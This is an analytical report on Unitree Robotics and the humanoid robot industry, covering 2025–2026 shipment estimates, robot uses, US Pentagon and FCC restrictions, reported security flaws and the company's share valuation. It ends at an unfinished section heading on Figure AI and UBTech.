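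Unitree still leads in quadrupeds, with more than 33,000 shipped in total and nearly 60 percent of the world market, according to the prospectus figures in Xinhua. In full-size humanoids, it was behind AgiBot even in 2025. IDC defines full-size as at least 1.5 meters tall, which excludes Unitree's 132-centimeter G1. Zhang (2026) reports in *IDC报告:2025年全球人形机器人出货量激增508%,智元领跑五大应用场景* that AgiBot led the category with 1,300 robots. Full-size robots brought in 41.6 percent of the industry's revenue in 2025.

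### Why the estimates differ

For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) sets the two research firms' world totals, 19,100 and 22,000, beside a much higher count. A Chinese industry alliance claims that Chinese makers alone shipped more than 30,000. Several differences in method can produce gaps like this:

- **Wheels.** Counterpoint ranks Galbot, which makes two-armed robots on wheels, among the humanoid makers.
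- **Shipped or sold.** Shipments include robots that customers have not yet formally accepted, which is why Unitree's 5,500 exceeds the 5,215 in its accounts.
- **Own use.** The bank Morgan Stanley leaves out prototypes, robots on trial before an order and robots that the maker uses itself, according to an article published by the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026).
- **Related buyers.** A maker can sell robots to a joint venture that it partly owns. These robots count as shipments but are weak evidence of outside demand.

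Many of the estimates also rely on what the companies report. Counterpoint and Smart Analytics Global rank the same five makers in the same order, and both give Unitree a share of exactly 31 percent, a match that Counterpoint itself points out. If both firms asked the same companies, their agreement adds little evidence that the estimates are right.

UBTech's accounts show that it sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China's humanoid robot makers explained* (2026), while Counterpoint's share for UBTech implies about 970. If UBTech sold few smaller humanoids, Counterpoint's estimate was about 5 percent too high. Its 2025 estimate for Unitree was nearly 20 percent too low. Errors of this size probably don't explain AgiBot's first-half lead of almost 40 percent over Unitree, but they could explain its third-quarter lead of about 10 percent.

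### What the robots are for

In 2025, more than 85 percent of humanoids went to performances, education, data collection and guided tours, according to IDC (2026). Industrial use is higher in Counterpoint's breakdown for 2026, but performances and research still dominate. The revenue shares below come from Counterpoint Research's *Chinese Enterprises Leading Global Commercialization Wave of Humanoid Robots*.

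| Use | Share of revenue, 2025 | Share of shipments, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shows and data collection | 48% | over 60%, including research |
| Reception, guidance and other services | 15% | about 19% |
| Manufacturing | 17% | 13% |
| Warehouses and logistics | 6% | 5% |

Smart Analytics Global says more than 70 percent of first-half shipments went to "industrial and commercial" uses, while Counterpoint says only 18 percent went to factories and warehouses together. Smart Analytics Global probably defines commercial use broadly enough to include shows, rental and reception work.

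Unitree sells its humanoids mainly for research, education and consumer use, while AgiBot and UBTech concentrate on commercial and industrial customers, according to Omdia's report in CGTN (2026). AgiBot is also strong in shows, and Counterpoint describes its small X2 as widely used in China's entertainment rental market.

Data collection is an unusual source of demand because the industry is buying robots to make later robots useful. Local governments pay for much of it. In The Straits Times' *China slows humanoid robot IPO rush as hype outruns reality* (2026), a source close to humanoid-robot investors said local governments could provide 80 to 90 percent of the initial investment in joint ventures with robot makers. The same source estimated that some companies' valuations could fall by 60 to 70 percent without revenue from data-collection centers.

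Chinese regulators now question whether such orders come from independent customers, and have slowed other humanoid makers' listings partly for that reason. In September, Shao Tianlan, who runs the robotics company Mech-Mind, alleged that some highly valued companies were using data centers, related-party deals and other unsustainable arrangements to build up revenue before listing. Shao competes with those companies for investors' money, but his complaint matches the regulators' concern. Unitree looks less exposed than most because it sells widely overseas and doesn't depend on any single customer.

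Eastmoney reports that most of the growth in the third quarter came from robots that serve people in parks, shops and other public places. AgiBot may have almost 1,000 robots in the Chimelong theme parks by the end of 2026. In factories and warehouses, humanoids were still mostly in trials, according to Ethan Qi, an associate director at Counterpoint quoted by Infox.ru.

Factories that want robots with AI can also buy machines other than humanoids. IDC estimates that Chinese industry spent about 5.74 billion yuan on embodied-AI robots in 2025, including 3.62 billion yuan on conventional industrial robots with AI added. In warehouses, specialized wheeled carriers still do most of the work that robots do.

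### Do customers buy again?

A company may buy one or two humanoids out of curiosity or to attract attention. A large second order is better evidence that the robots are worth their price. There is little public evidence of such orders, but some projects have grown well beyond a trial.

Galbot has the clearest case. Its robots fetch products in pharmacies in a project with Meituan that, according to Counterpoint, has moved from a pilot to regular operation. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that a Galbot executive told the newspaper El País the company had deployed more than 1,200 robots, including in about 200 shops across nearly 50 Chinese cities. Pharmacies suit robots because the shelves stay in place and most products come in boxes.

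AgiBot has put its G2 robots on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts. It says more than 1,000 of its robots work in Chinese factories, about 5 percent of the more than 20,000 it has sold. UBTech has raised its 2026 shipment target for its Walker S factory robots to 5,000, up from 2,000 to 3,000. These reports come from the makers or from analysts who follow them, and they don't include how many tasks a robot completes per hour, how often it makes errors or how much human help it needs. A buyer would need all three figures to work out whether the robot saves money.

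Toyota has the largest plan. Infox.ru reports that it plans to deploy 400,000 humanoids at its production sites worldwide, but gives no timetable or supplier. That is almost as many robots as some analysts expect the whole world to buy in 2030. Firm orders on that scale would be larger than all the trials so far combined.

### Falling prices

Unitree has lowered its prices as it has grown. The G1 cost about $16,000 when mass production began in 2024 and now starts at $13,500. The R1 Air costs $4,900 and the full-size H2 costs $29,900, before tax and shipping. Rivals such as EngineAI sell in the same range. Its T800 starts at about £20,600 in China.

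Counterpoint's shipment estimate suggests that Unitree's average revenue per humanoid has fallen much faster than these list prices:

- Unitree's total revenue in the first half of 2026: about 1,152 million yuan.
- Divided by 7,000 humanoids: about 165,000 yuan each.
- Average revenue per humanoid in 2025: 166,400 yuan.

Even if all of Unitree's revenue had come from humanoids, their average price would have been slightly lower than in 2025. Unitree also sold many quadrupeds, so the true average must be much lower. If humanoids brought in 60 percent of revenue, their average price was about 99,000 yuan, down 41 percent from 2025. With Smart Analytics Global's lower count of humanoids, it was about 117,000 yuan. Some of the fall probably comes from customers choosing the cheaper R1, and some from price cuts.

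UBTech gets far more revenue per robot. Its 921 full-size humanoids brought in 590 million yuan in the first half, including services. On the same 60 percent assumption, Unitree brought in about 690 million yuan from 7,000 robots. Unitree therefore looks much bigger than UBTech when market share is measured by number of robots, but their humanoid revenues may be fairly close.

Prices will probably keep falling. China has more than 200 humanoid makers, and the research firm GGII expects at least 15 percent of the country's makers to fail or be acquired within three years. Makers short of cash may sell robots at a loss to stay in business. Unitree also warns that rental demand could drop, which would push prices down further. The company concedes in the 宇树科技 prospectus that ordinary consumers do not yet have an essential need for humanoids, so households are unlikely to replace rental firms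 as buyers soon.

### Will the boom last?

Analysts at the bank HSBC wrote in mid-July that the surge in shipments "could be illusionary", Gordon reports. They expect it to fade within one to two years unless robot makers' AI models improve significantly. This is plausible because many current buyers need only a limited number of robots. A laboratory that has bought three G1s may not need a fourth, and audiences may tire of dancing robots. To keep growing, makers would then need customers who want robots for practical work, but today's task models are not good enough for most of it.

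Wang himself expects a breakthrough in two to ten years. This gives HSBC's view some support, since even his earliest date falls at about the end of HSBC's period.

Most published forecasts are far more optimistic.

| Forecaster | Shipments in 2026 | Shipments in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| IDC | not given | over 510,000 worldwide |
| Smart Analytics Global | 60,000 worldwide | 500,000 worldwide |
| Counterpoint | over 50,000 worldwide | not given |
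| Morgan Stanley | 50,000 in China | 446,000 in China |

Omdia goes further and expects annual shipments to pass 1 million in the early 2030s. IDC expects better hardware to drive much of the growth. Morgan Stanley expects growth because the robots are moving from stage shows into factories, shops and restaurants, according to The Next Web's *Morgan Stanley doubles its China robot forecast again* (2026). Counterpoint expects services and industry to overtake shows, data collection and research as the main sources of growth within five years. It argues that adding world models to vision-language-action models will help robots cope with unfamiliar tasks.

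Recent forecasts have been too low. In June, Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for 2026 sales in China from about 28,000 to 50,000. In April, TrendForce's *China’s Humanoid Robot Output to Up 94% in 2026* (2026) predicted that Chinese output would grow by up to 94 percent and that Unitree and AgiBot would together make nearly 80 percent of shipments. By Counterpoint's count, world shipments rose almost 300 percent in the first half, and the two companies' combined share had fallen to 55 percent by the third quarter. But these forecasts underestimated a boom in demand for robots used in shows, research and data collection, so their errors are weak evidence about factory demand in 2030.

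If makers ship as many robots in the fourth quarter of 2026 as in the third, the year's total will be about 54,000. Reaching IDC's forecast of 510,000 in 2030 would then take growth of about 75 percent a year. Services, factories and warehouses take roughly 37 percent of shipments, or about 20,000 robots in 2026. If demand for shows, data collection and research stays at its 2026 level, shipments to services, factories and warehouses would have to grow about 24-fold by 2030 to meet the forecast. Even if demand for the other uses triples, they would have to grow about 20-fold.

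That growth might also favor bigger robots than the ones Unitree mostly sells. Morgan Stanley expects the Chinese market to be worth $15 billion in 2030, or about $34,000 per robot. Unitree probably earned less than half that per humanoid in the first half of 2026.

Shipments kept rising in the third quarter, and the growth came from customers outside research, which is mild evidence against HSBC's view. However, greeting visitors in a theme park takes much less skill than assembling a product, and the number of parks is limited. Counterpoint expects logistics companies, electronics makers and carmakers to expand their use of humanoids more noticeably in the first half of 2027.

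## Why has the United States restricted Unitree, and what could that cost it?

The US government says it has restricted Unitree because the company contributes to China's military and because foreign-made robots in general are a security risk. Unitree can still sell its current models to American universities and companies, but since 28 July 2026 it has needed a special exemption to sell any new model. The United States accounted for 13.3 percent of Unitree's revenue in 2025, or about 226 million yuan ($33 million).

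### Three measures with very different effects

| Date | Measure | Legal effect on Unitree |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | A congressional committee asks for an investigation | None |
| June 2026 | The Pentagon lists Unitree as a Chinese military company | It cannot sell to the Department of Defense |
| July 2026 | A regulator bans new foreign-made robots | It cannot sell new models in the US without an exemption |

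The House Select Committee on China asked the Department of Defense, the Department of Commerce and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to look into Unitree's alleged connections with the People's Liberation Army and with "military-civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between civilian companies and the armed forces. The request did not oblige the agencies to act, but two of the three have since taken measures that affect Unitree.

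The Commerce Department could do Unitree the most damage by adding it to its Entity List of foreign companies that US exporters may supply only with a license. In June 2026 the Washington think tank FDD (2026) urged the department to formally investigate whether companies such as Unitree belong on the list.

### The Pentagon's list

On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon published a list of 188 companies that it believes help China's military and operate in the United States. Unitree was a new addition, along with Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon publishes annual list of companies working in US aiding Chinese military* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that the department had announced an almost identical list on 13 February and then withdrawn it.

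The law behind the list, Section 1260H of the 2021 defense act, only requires the Pentagon to publish the names. Other laws set the penalties. Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon has been barred from signing or renewing contracts with listed companies, and a ban on buying from them indirectly follows a year later, according to The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree*. This probably costs Unitree little directly, since its main customers are universities and technology companies. But some of these customers do research for the Pentagon and may choose another supplier to be safe.

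Unitree's place on the Pentagon's list could also lead to a ban on Americans trading its shares. Every two years the President must report to Congress on whether any company on that list belongs on a separate Treasury list (Cleary Trade Watch, 2026). Americans may not buy or sell the publicly traded securities of companies on the Treasury list. A ban would probably have little effect on Unitree's share price, because the shares trade only in Shanghai, where most investors are Chinese.

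A further measure, the GUARD Act, is part of the defense bill that the House passed on 22 July. It would stop the Pentagon from buying humanoids made by foreign adversaries, including China (Cleary Trade Watch, 2026). The Pentagon already cannot buy from Unitree, so the measure would change little for the company, but it would extend the restriction to Chinese humanoid makers that are not on the list.

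### What the robot ban covers

The FCC regulates electronic devices that can emit radio signals. Most electronics need its authorization before anyone can import, market or sell them in the United States. It also keeps a Covered List of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk. Equipment on this list cannot get a new authorization. On 28 July 2026, the FCC added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to the list.

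The decision came from the White House. Under the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019, the FCC can change the list only when national security authorities tell it to, and it must comply when they do. According to the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters* (2026), a group of agencies convened by the White House sent its finding to the FCC on 27 July, and the FCC acted the next day.

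The definition covers mobile machines, including humanoids, quadrupeds and autonomous wheeled robots. Fenwick, a law firm, and CAICT's *United States* list some of the conditions. The robot must be able to move or navigate on land, for example, and to operate at a distance from a person by following commands or responding to its sensors. Several things fall outside the ban:

- **Approved models.** Shops and distributors can keep importing and selling any model that the FCC authorized earlier.
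- **Robots already bought.** Owners can go on using them.
- **Federal purchases.** The ban does not affect sales to federal agencies, according to the fact sheet from the FCC (2026), although other laws may.
- **Some types of machine.** Humanoid.guide's *FCC humanoid robot ban blocks future foreign made models* lists industrial arms, stationary robots and robots under 4.4 pounds (2 kg).
- **Exempted models.** The Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, can grant a "conditional approval" to a robot or a class of robots.

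The ban depends on where a robot is made, so an American company that builds its humanoids in China needs an exemption too. Huawei and the camera maker Hikvision are on the Covered List by name, which subjects them to further restrictions that do not apply to Unitree.

Unitree's six main models are all approved: the G1, H2 and R1 humanoids and the Go2, B2 and A2 quadrupeds. Its board secretary, Fu Fenghua, told investors at a Unitree question session on 7 August that the ban therefore did not affect current sales of its main products. Ten days later, Unitree unveiled a robot called "Superman", which it would need a conditional approval to sell in the United States unless the FCC had already authorized it. The department that decides on such approvals also lists Unitree as a Chinese military company, so Unitree's chances of getting one look poor.

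### The rules could still change

The FCC's rules on foreign drones show how quickly such a ban can change. The agency put the drones on its Covered List in December 2025 and had revised the entry four times by 21 July 2026. The current version exempts toy drones and models that the Pentagon has cleared. But the FCC has proposed to stop imports of some "military-grade" drones that it had already approved, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

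A similar step for robots would hurt Unitree much more than the present ban. The company warns in its updated prospectus that the FCC could revoke its existing authorizations or extend the ban to approved models (Ma, 2026, *China’s Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions*).

Beijing quickly accused the United States of protectionism (AP's *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026)). China's commerce ministry said that the ban discriminated against Chinese companies despite being presented as non-discriminatory, and threatened countermeasures. The claim of discrimination has good support. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* describes the ban as neutral in its wording but "widely understood" to target China. Reuters, which Ma cites, reported that many suppliers from other countries are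 likely to get exemptions, as they did for drones and routers.

### How strong is the evidence of military ties?

Armed forces have used Unitree's robots, and at least one carried a weapon during a Chinese exercise. The best-known public examples do not show that Unitree sold robots to the Chinese army or helped put weapons on them.

In May 2024, Chinese state television showed a robot dog with an automatic rifle on its back during joint exercises with Cambodia. The Guardian identified the robot as a Unitree Go2. The footage is good evidence that the Chinese army had the robot and was interested in using it as a weapon, but it doesn't show who sold the robot or who fitted the rifle.

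Unitree responded that it does not sell to the People's Liberation Army. That is compatible with the footage, because about half of its product revenue comes from distributors and online sales, and an army could easily get a consumer robot dog through a third party. Unitree's statement would be more convincing if the company explained how it checks who its distributors sell to.

The US Marines have done much the same thing. In September 2023, they fixed an anti-tank rocket launcher to a Unitree Go1 at a training center in California. Few people would conclude from this that Unitree supplies the American military, and a picture of an armed robot is similarly little evidence of its maker's intentions. The test also shows that soldiers can turn a cheap civilian robot into a weapon carrier, which is a reason to worry about the technology whoever makes it.

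In 2022 Unitree pledged "not to weaponize our robots or enable others to do so". That August it also denied reports that Russian forces were using a Go1. Unitree may well not weaponize robots itself, but it sells robots designed for customers to modify, which makes it hard to avoid enabling others to weaponize them.

Kharon, a US firm that researches companies' links to sanctions and security risks, found a more recent connection. It runs through a Hangzhou company called Baweitong:

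1. In February 2026 Baweitong signed a cooperation agreement with Wuba Intelligent Technology, which makes an armed "robot wolf" for the Chinese army. Wuba belongs to a large state-owned defense group.
2. In March 2026 Baweitong and Unitree released a robot dog for firefighting reconnaissance.

Unitree has a partner that also works with a weapons maker. Kharon's account does not show that Unitree's technology went into the wolf, or that Unitree dealt with Wuba. Such links are probably common in China, where state-owned groups buy and develop so much technology. But they make it easier for civilian technology to reach the army, which is what US officials worry about.

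The Pentagon doesn't need proof that a company sells to the Chinese military to list it under Section 1260H. The law covers indirect as well as direct ties, and it includes companies that contribute to military-civil fusion. According to the official notice, the Deputy Secretary determined that every company on the list meets the legal definition (Department of Defense, 2026). Unitree's listing is therefore weak evidence that it sells to the Chinese army.

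### Security flaws in the robots

The evidence of security problems is stronger, because researchers found them by examining the robots and their software.

In spring 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre reported that the Go1 contained a remote-access service that Unitree had not told customers about. It could give the company access to a robot over the internet, and through the robot to other devices on the same network. Unitree denied that this was a deliberate backdoor, called it a vulnerability and said it had fixed it. The finding does not settle what Unitree intended, because a forgotten maintenance tool and a deliberate backdoor can look the same in the software, but the risk to a laboratory with a Go1 on its network did not depend on intent.

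In September 2025 the same researchers reported a weakness in the Bluetooth connection of the Go2, B2, G1 and H1 robots. An attacker within radio range could take full control of a robot, which could then infect other Unitree robots nearby. Programs that spread this way, called worms, are especially dangerous for buyers who keep many robots together, such as rental firms and universities.

**Data sent without notice.** Also in September 2025, Makris, Finisterre and Víctor Mayoral-Vilches of the robot security firm Alias Robotics found that the G1 humanoid collected data from several kinds of sensors and sent it to outside servers without telling the operator. They also warned that an attacker could use a G1 to attack other computers. Their study does not show that the Chinese government received the data or that anyone misused it.

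Unitree at first declined to comment on the September findings. At the end of that month, it announced it had completed most of the fixes and would send them to customers as updates.

These flaws match the dangers cited by the US agencies, which warn in their finding that foreign robots could collect data for surveillance and that attackers could "remotely commandeer" them. But the ban does little about the robots with known problems. The G1, Go2 and B2 all had the Bluetooth flaw and remain on sale in the United States. A new model would need an exemption even if its security were better.

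The FCC still lets makers repair robots it has already approved. Those robots can receive software updates, including security fixes, until at least 1 January 2029, according to Security Affairs' *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks*. Without such updates, the ban could have made existing robots less safe.

The ban makes more sense as a way to reduce American dependence on foreign robots, the other reason the agencies give. Over several years, it should help American makers, and foreign makers with exemptions, compete with Unitree.

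### How much revenue is at risk?

The updated prospectus gives the US share of revenue for each of the last three years, and 郑 and Caixin's *宇树IPO员工认购2.7亿元 来自美国的收入占13.30%* (2026) report the same figure for 2025. Multiplying the shares by total revenue gives the amounts:

| Year | US share of revenue | US revenue (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18.39% | about 29 |
| 2024 | 19.54% | about 77 |
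| 2025 | 13.30% | about 226 |

Gordon puts the US share of Unitree's 2025 sales at 18 percent, which would be about 306 million yuan. That percentage is too high and seems to come from an earlier period. Unitree's US sales almost tripled in 2025, but their share of its total sales fell.

If Unitree had lost all its US sales in 2025, the effect on profit would have been larger than the effect on revenue:

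- Revenue lost: 226 million yuan.
- Gross profit lost, at the company's average margin of 60.4 percent: about 137 million yuan.
- Compared with adjusted net profit of 591 million yuan: 23 percent, before any saving on tax or overheads.

This is roughly the worst case for direct sales at the 2025 level. Unitree would still have made a healthy profit. It might also have kept some of the revenue, because the exemption for arms and stationary robots probably covers some of its other products.

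Under the current rules, the loss will come gradually as the approved models become outdated. Unitree replaced the Go1 after about two years and the B1 after about one. At that pace, its American customers could have only older models to choose from by 2028, while customers elsewhere buy newer ones. Unitree can slow the decline by improving the approved models' software and cutting their prices.

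Lost growth may matter more to Unitree than lost sales. The United States contributed about 11 percent of the company's revenue growth in 2025. Kangyuxiao Li of Morningstar, quoted by Gordon, wrote that losing access to the US market could "noticeably affect" growth because Unitree has been unusually successful at selling low-cost robots abroad.

### Is there any effect yet?

Unitree's third-quarter results show no clear effect from the ban, but they are a poor test because the ban was in force for about two of the three months and left every main model on sale. Revenue fell by about 9 percent from the second quarter, compared with about 25 percent between the same two quarters of 2025, when there was no ban.

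US sales could also have risen or fallen without much effect on the quarterly total. If the US still accounted for about 13 percent of revenue, halving US sales would have reduced total revenue by less than 7 percent. US sales may instead have risen because some American customers bought early, fearing a stricter ban. Figures for US sales in 2026 would be much better evidence than the quarterly total.

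### What both sides lose

Li also points out that Unitree could lose American customers' feedback, which helps it improve its products. Laboratories publish software for its robots and find faults in them. If American researchers switch to another maker's robots, much of that work will move with them. Laboratories in Europe and Asia could replace some of it.

American researchers and companies would also suffer. In early June 2026, days before the Pentagon published its list, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that Nvidia would build a humanoid with Unitree. Nvidia was to provide the "brain" and Unitree the body, 郑 reports. Apple's researchers tested their humanoid control system on a G1. If two of the richest American technology companies use Unitree's robots, smaller laboratories probably have few alternatives at a similar price.

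According to Gordon, start-ups that build their own robots may also struggle to make affordable products without cheap Chinese components, and some have resorted to carrying them into the country in their luggage. The Covered List's entry for robots does not mention components, while its entry for drones explicitly includes them. Adding robot components to the list would therefore hurt American robot makers as well as Chinese suppliers.

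Liu Gang, a Chinese economist quoted by Ma in the state newspaper Global Times, argues that the ban will raise costs and slow robotics research in the United States without reducing Unitree's technical ability. His argument about costs is plausible despite the source, but his claim about Unitree is less certain, because its technical ability depends partly on American suppliers.

### The larger risk is losing parts

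About 20 percent of the materials Unitree buys are imported, through distributors in China. In 2025 these cost very roughly 110 million yuan. That is only half the value of its US sales, but Unitree may need these parts for robots it sells everywhere.

The 宇树科技 prospectus does not name the foreign brands. Kharon traced three of the suppliers and found that their product ranges point to well-known Western companies:

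| Unitree's supplier | Likely source of the parts | Use in a robot |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing Plink AI | Nvidia's Jetson modules | Running AI models on board |
| Shanghai Yaoli | Intel and RealSense | Depth cameras and computer boards |
| Weikeng | US and European chip companies | Controlling the power to the motors |

The Jetson link is the best established, since Nvidia has named Unitree as an early user of its latest module. Cheung, a researcher at the Jamestown Foundation quoted by Kharon, thinks the 20 percent figure understates Unitree's dependence. He also found important parts from Japan and Germany, and parts made in China may rely on foreign machines and technology.

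Losing some of its American suppliers would hurt Unitree more than losing its American customers. Neither the Pentagon's list nor the FCC's ban stops American companies from selling these parts to Unitree, but being added to the Commerce Department's Entity List could. Unitree might then have to redesign its robots around Chinese chips and cameras, which would take time and might make them less useful to laboratories that already write software for Nvidia's modules.

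## What growth would justify the share price?

Unitree's shares closed at about 746 yuan on 1 December 2026, which valued the company at 302 billion yuan ($45 billion). For a buyer at that price to earn 10 percent a year, Unitree's profit would have to grow by about 50 percent a year for eight or nine years, even if investors still paid 40 times earnings at the end. Its adjusted profit fell in the first nine months of 2026. Recent price targets from banks that follow the company range from 347 to 1,060 yuan.

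### How expensive the shares are

The ratios were already high at the issue price, and by 1 December they were almost five times as high. The figures for the year to September 2026 combine the 2025 accounts with the nine-month results.

| Measure | Amount (million yuan) | Market value ÷ amount |
|---|---|---|
| Net profit, 2025 | 278 | 1,085 |
| Adjusted net profit, 2025 | 591 | 511 |
| Revenue, 2025 | 1,699 | 178 |
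| Net profit, year to September 2026 | about 561 | about 540 |
| Adjusted net profit, year to September 2026 | about 510 | about 590 |
| Revenue, year to September 2026 | about 2,350 | about 128 |

Unitree has roughly 8.5 billion yuan in cash after the offering, less than 3 percent of its market value, so nearly all of the share price depends on future profits.

In its notice of 26 October, Unitree gave a price-earnings ratio of 465, less than half the ratio on 2025 net profit in the table. The share price was lower that day, at 672 yuan, but most of the difference comes from the choice of year. The notice used trailing earnings, meaning the profit of the latest four published quarters, which then ended in June 2026. The half-year results in 钛媒体's *宇树科技高开629%，总市值达4449亿* (2026) allow a check:

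- Net profit for 2025: 278 million yuan.
- First half of 2025: a loss of 32 million, so the second half brought in 310 million.
- First half of 2026: 274 million.
- Trailing profit: 310 + 274 = 584 million.
- Market value on 26 October: 271.8 billion ÷ 584 million = 465.

Unitree recorded the large charge for employee shares in the first half of 2025, so it reduces 2025 profit but isn't included in the trailing figure. In late August Ma gave a ratio of about 877, based on 2025 profit. The company's market value had risen by about 14 percent by October, although comparing the two ratios would suggest that the shares had become much cheaper.

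### Working backwards from the price

The average price-earnings ratio in Unitree's official industry category was 38.5 in October. At a ratio of 40, a market value of 302 billion yuan requires an annual profit of about 7.5 billion, almost 13 times Unitree's adjusted profit for 2025.

How long that takes depends on the growth rate, and also on what shareholders want to earn while they wait. If the share price has to rise by 10 percent a year, the profit needed to support it rises by 10 percent a year too. The number of years is

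t = ln(V ÷ 40E) ÷ ln((1 + g) ÷ (1 + r)),

where V is the market value now, E the starting profit, g the yearly growth in profit and r the yearly return. The table starts from the 2025 adjusted profit and ignores dividends and any new shares.

| Profit growth per year | Years needed if the share price stays flat | Years needed if it rises 10% a year | Annual profit by then, with the 10% return (billion yuan) |
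|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9.7 | 15.2 | 32 |
| 50% | 6.3 | 8.2 | 16.5 |
| 75% | 4.6 | 5.5 | 12.7 |
| 100% | 3.7 | 4.3 | 11.3 |

These times are somewhat too short because profit is now below its 2025 level. If full-year adjusted profit falls by 19 percent in 2026, as it did in the first nine months, growth starts from about 480 million yuan. At 50 percent growth a year, the wait is then about nine years, until late 2035. A ratio of 40 is also generous for a company past its fastest growth. With a ratio of 25, the wait is about a year and a half longer.

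Unitree's sales are growing fast enough for now, but its costs are growing faster. The extra research spending could raise profit later, so one bad year is little guide to profit in 2035. It does weaken the simplest argument for the share price, which assumes that profit rises automatically with sales.

### Working forwards from robot sales

The same question can start from the robots. IDC's forecast of 510,000 humanoids in 2030 is a convenient base. The other numbers here are round assumptions for illustration:

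- Unitree sells a quarter of the 510,000: 127,500 humanoids.
- At 80,000 yuan each: 10.2 billion yuan of revenue.
- At a net margin of 20 percent: about 2.0 billion yuan of profit.

A shareholder who wants a 10 percent annual return from the December price needs Unitree to be worth about 442 billion yuan at the end of 2030. At 40 times earnings, that value requires an annual profit of about 11 billion yuan. The profit in the illustration is less than a fifth of that. If revenue from quadrupeds and components grew to five times its 2025 level, it would add only about 0.8 billion yuan of profit at the same margin.

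The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Low value | Profit (billion yuan) | High value | Profit (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World shipments | 250,000 | 1.0 | 1 million | 4.0 |
| Unitree's share | 10% | 0.8 | 35% | 2.9 |
| Average price | 40,000 yuan | 1.0 | 160,000 yuan | 4.1 |
| Net margin | 10% | 1.0 | 35% | 3.6 |

The high values for price and margin are close to what Unitree achieved in 2025, and the high share is a little above its share in early 2026. Any one of these high values alone gives a profit of less than half of 11 billion. With IDC's shipments and all three high values, profit reaches about 10 billion. So the company would have to keep roughly its 2025 prices and margins while selling 34 times as many humanoids.

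The average price probably matters most, because the table understates its effect. The table keeps the margin at 20 percent when the price changes, which assumes that costs change in proportion. In the illustration, each robot sells for 80,000 yuan and costs 64,000 in total, for a profit of 16,000. If competition pushes the price down by 10 percent and costs stay the same, the profit per robot falls by half to 8,000, before any tax savings. Selling 10 percent fewer robots would reduce total profit by only about 10 percent. Unitree's average price per humanoid already seems to have fallen steeply in the first half of 2026.

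### What analysts think the shares are worth

| Date (2026) | Bank | Rating | Target (yuan) | Compared with 746 yuan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 August | Nomura | Buy | 370 | −50% |
| Late September or October | Bank of America | Underperform | 350 | −53% |
| 25 October | JPMorgan | Overweight, up from underweight | 995, up from 300 | +33% |
| 24 November | JPMorgan | Overweight | 1,060 | +42% |
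| 26 November | Goldman Sachs | Sell | 347.10 | −53% |

Nomura rated the shares a "buy" but set a target price of less than half the first day's close. The target was well above the issue price, so the rating was probably meant for investors buying in the offering. Gordon quotes Nomura's reasons, which were Unitree's fast product development and its "first-mover advantage". The shares have never traded as low as 370 yuan on the exchange. Gordon also quotes Morningstar on the US ban, but gives no target price from the firm.

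*宇树科技，暴力反弹后的巨大分歧* (国际金融报, 2026) reports that Bank of America had few concerns about Unitree other than its valuation. The bank thought the share price already reflected success that had yet to appear in the company's accounts.

JPMorgan had been even more skeptical. It saw orders coming mainly from research, developers and small trials, with little repeat business. Then, on 22 October, Wang told a conference that the breakthrough in physical AI could come in one to two years, or two to three if progress was slow, compared with the two to ten years he had given in August. JPMorgan raised its forecast of Unitree's 2028 sales from 40,000 robots to 110,000. It now expects revenue of 13.3 billion yuan that year, up 173 percent from 2027, and an adjusted profit of 3.2 billion yuan.

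JPMorgan's target price of 995 yuan for December 2027 values Unitree at 30 times the forecast revenue for 2028 and about 126 times the forecast profit. Even if JPMorgan is right about 2028, buyers at that price would still be paying for growth well into the 2030s.

A founder's remark is weak evidence for almost tripling a sales forecast, particularly when most of his wealth is in the shares. Wang is optimistic because he thinks OpenAI's GPT-6 has made a breakthrough in robotics more likely and that its successor could affect the field directly, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Pourquoi Goldman Sachs recommande de vendre Unitree Robotics* (2026). But Zhang reports that in November Wang told business leaders in Shenzhen that handling unfamiliar tasks without extra training was still one of the industry's biggest problems.

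JPMorgan raised its target price a second time, to 1,060 yuan, saying that investors increasingly see Unitree as a builder of robot "brains" and an ecosystem as well as hardware. A forum user, 年年的扶瑶 (2026), copied the news without naming the bank, but the new target is consistent with the 713-yuan gap between JPMorgan's and Goldman's targets in the headline of 每日经济新闻's *高盛喊卖出、摩根大通喊买入！ 宇树科技引发多空激辩 目标价相差713元* (2026).

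Goldman is the most useful of the skeptics because it is very optimistic about humanoids. It expects world shipments to grow from 75,000 in 2026 to 6.5 million in 2035, when the market would be worth $138 billion, according to 金融界's *高盛首次覆盖宇树科技给予“卖出”评级，目标价347.1元* (2026). Its doubts are about who will earn the money. Research and education, Unitree's best market, would shrink from 26 percent of shipments to 2 percent, while industrial use would grow from 26 to 39 percent. Jacqueline Du, who leads Goldman's research on Chinese industrial technology, thinks the share price assumes three things about Unitree:

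- It is among the world's top three makers in 2035.
- It sells more than 15 percent of all humanoids.
- It keeps an operating margin (profit before interest and tax, as a share of revenue) of at least 25 percent in the long run.

Unitree has beaten that share and margin in the laboratory market, but Du sees no proof yet that it can do so in factories. A forum post by 顾丽马迪 (2026) gives Goldman's central forecast as a 6 percent share and a 15 percent margin. The post is a weak source, but its numbers fit the low target. They would give Unitree about a quarter of the profit it would earn in Du's scenario.

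Goldman's market forecast is uncertain. Early in 2026 the bank expected 1.38 million humanoids in 2035, according to Tiger Brokers' *Goldman Sachs on "Spring Festival Gala Robots"*. It has since raised that number almost fivefold but still recommends selling Unitree.

### Figure AI and UBTech

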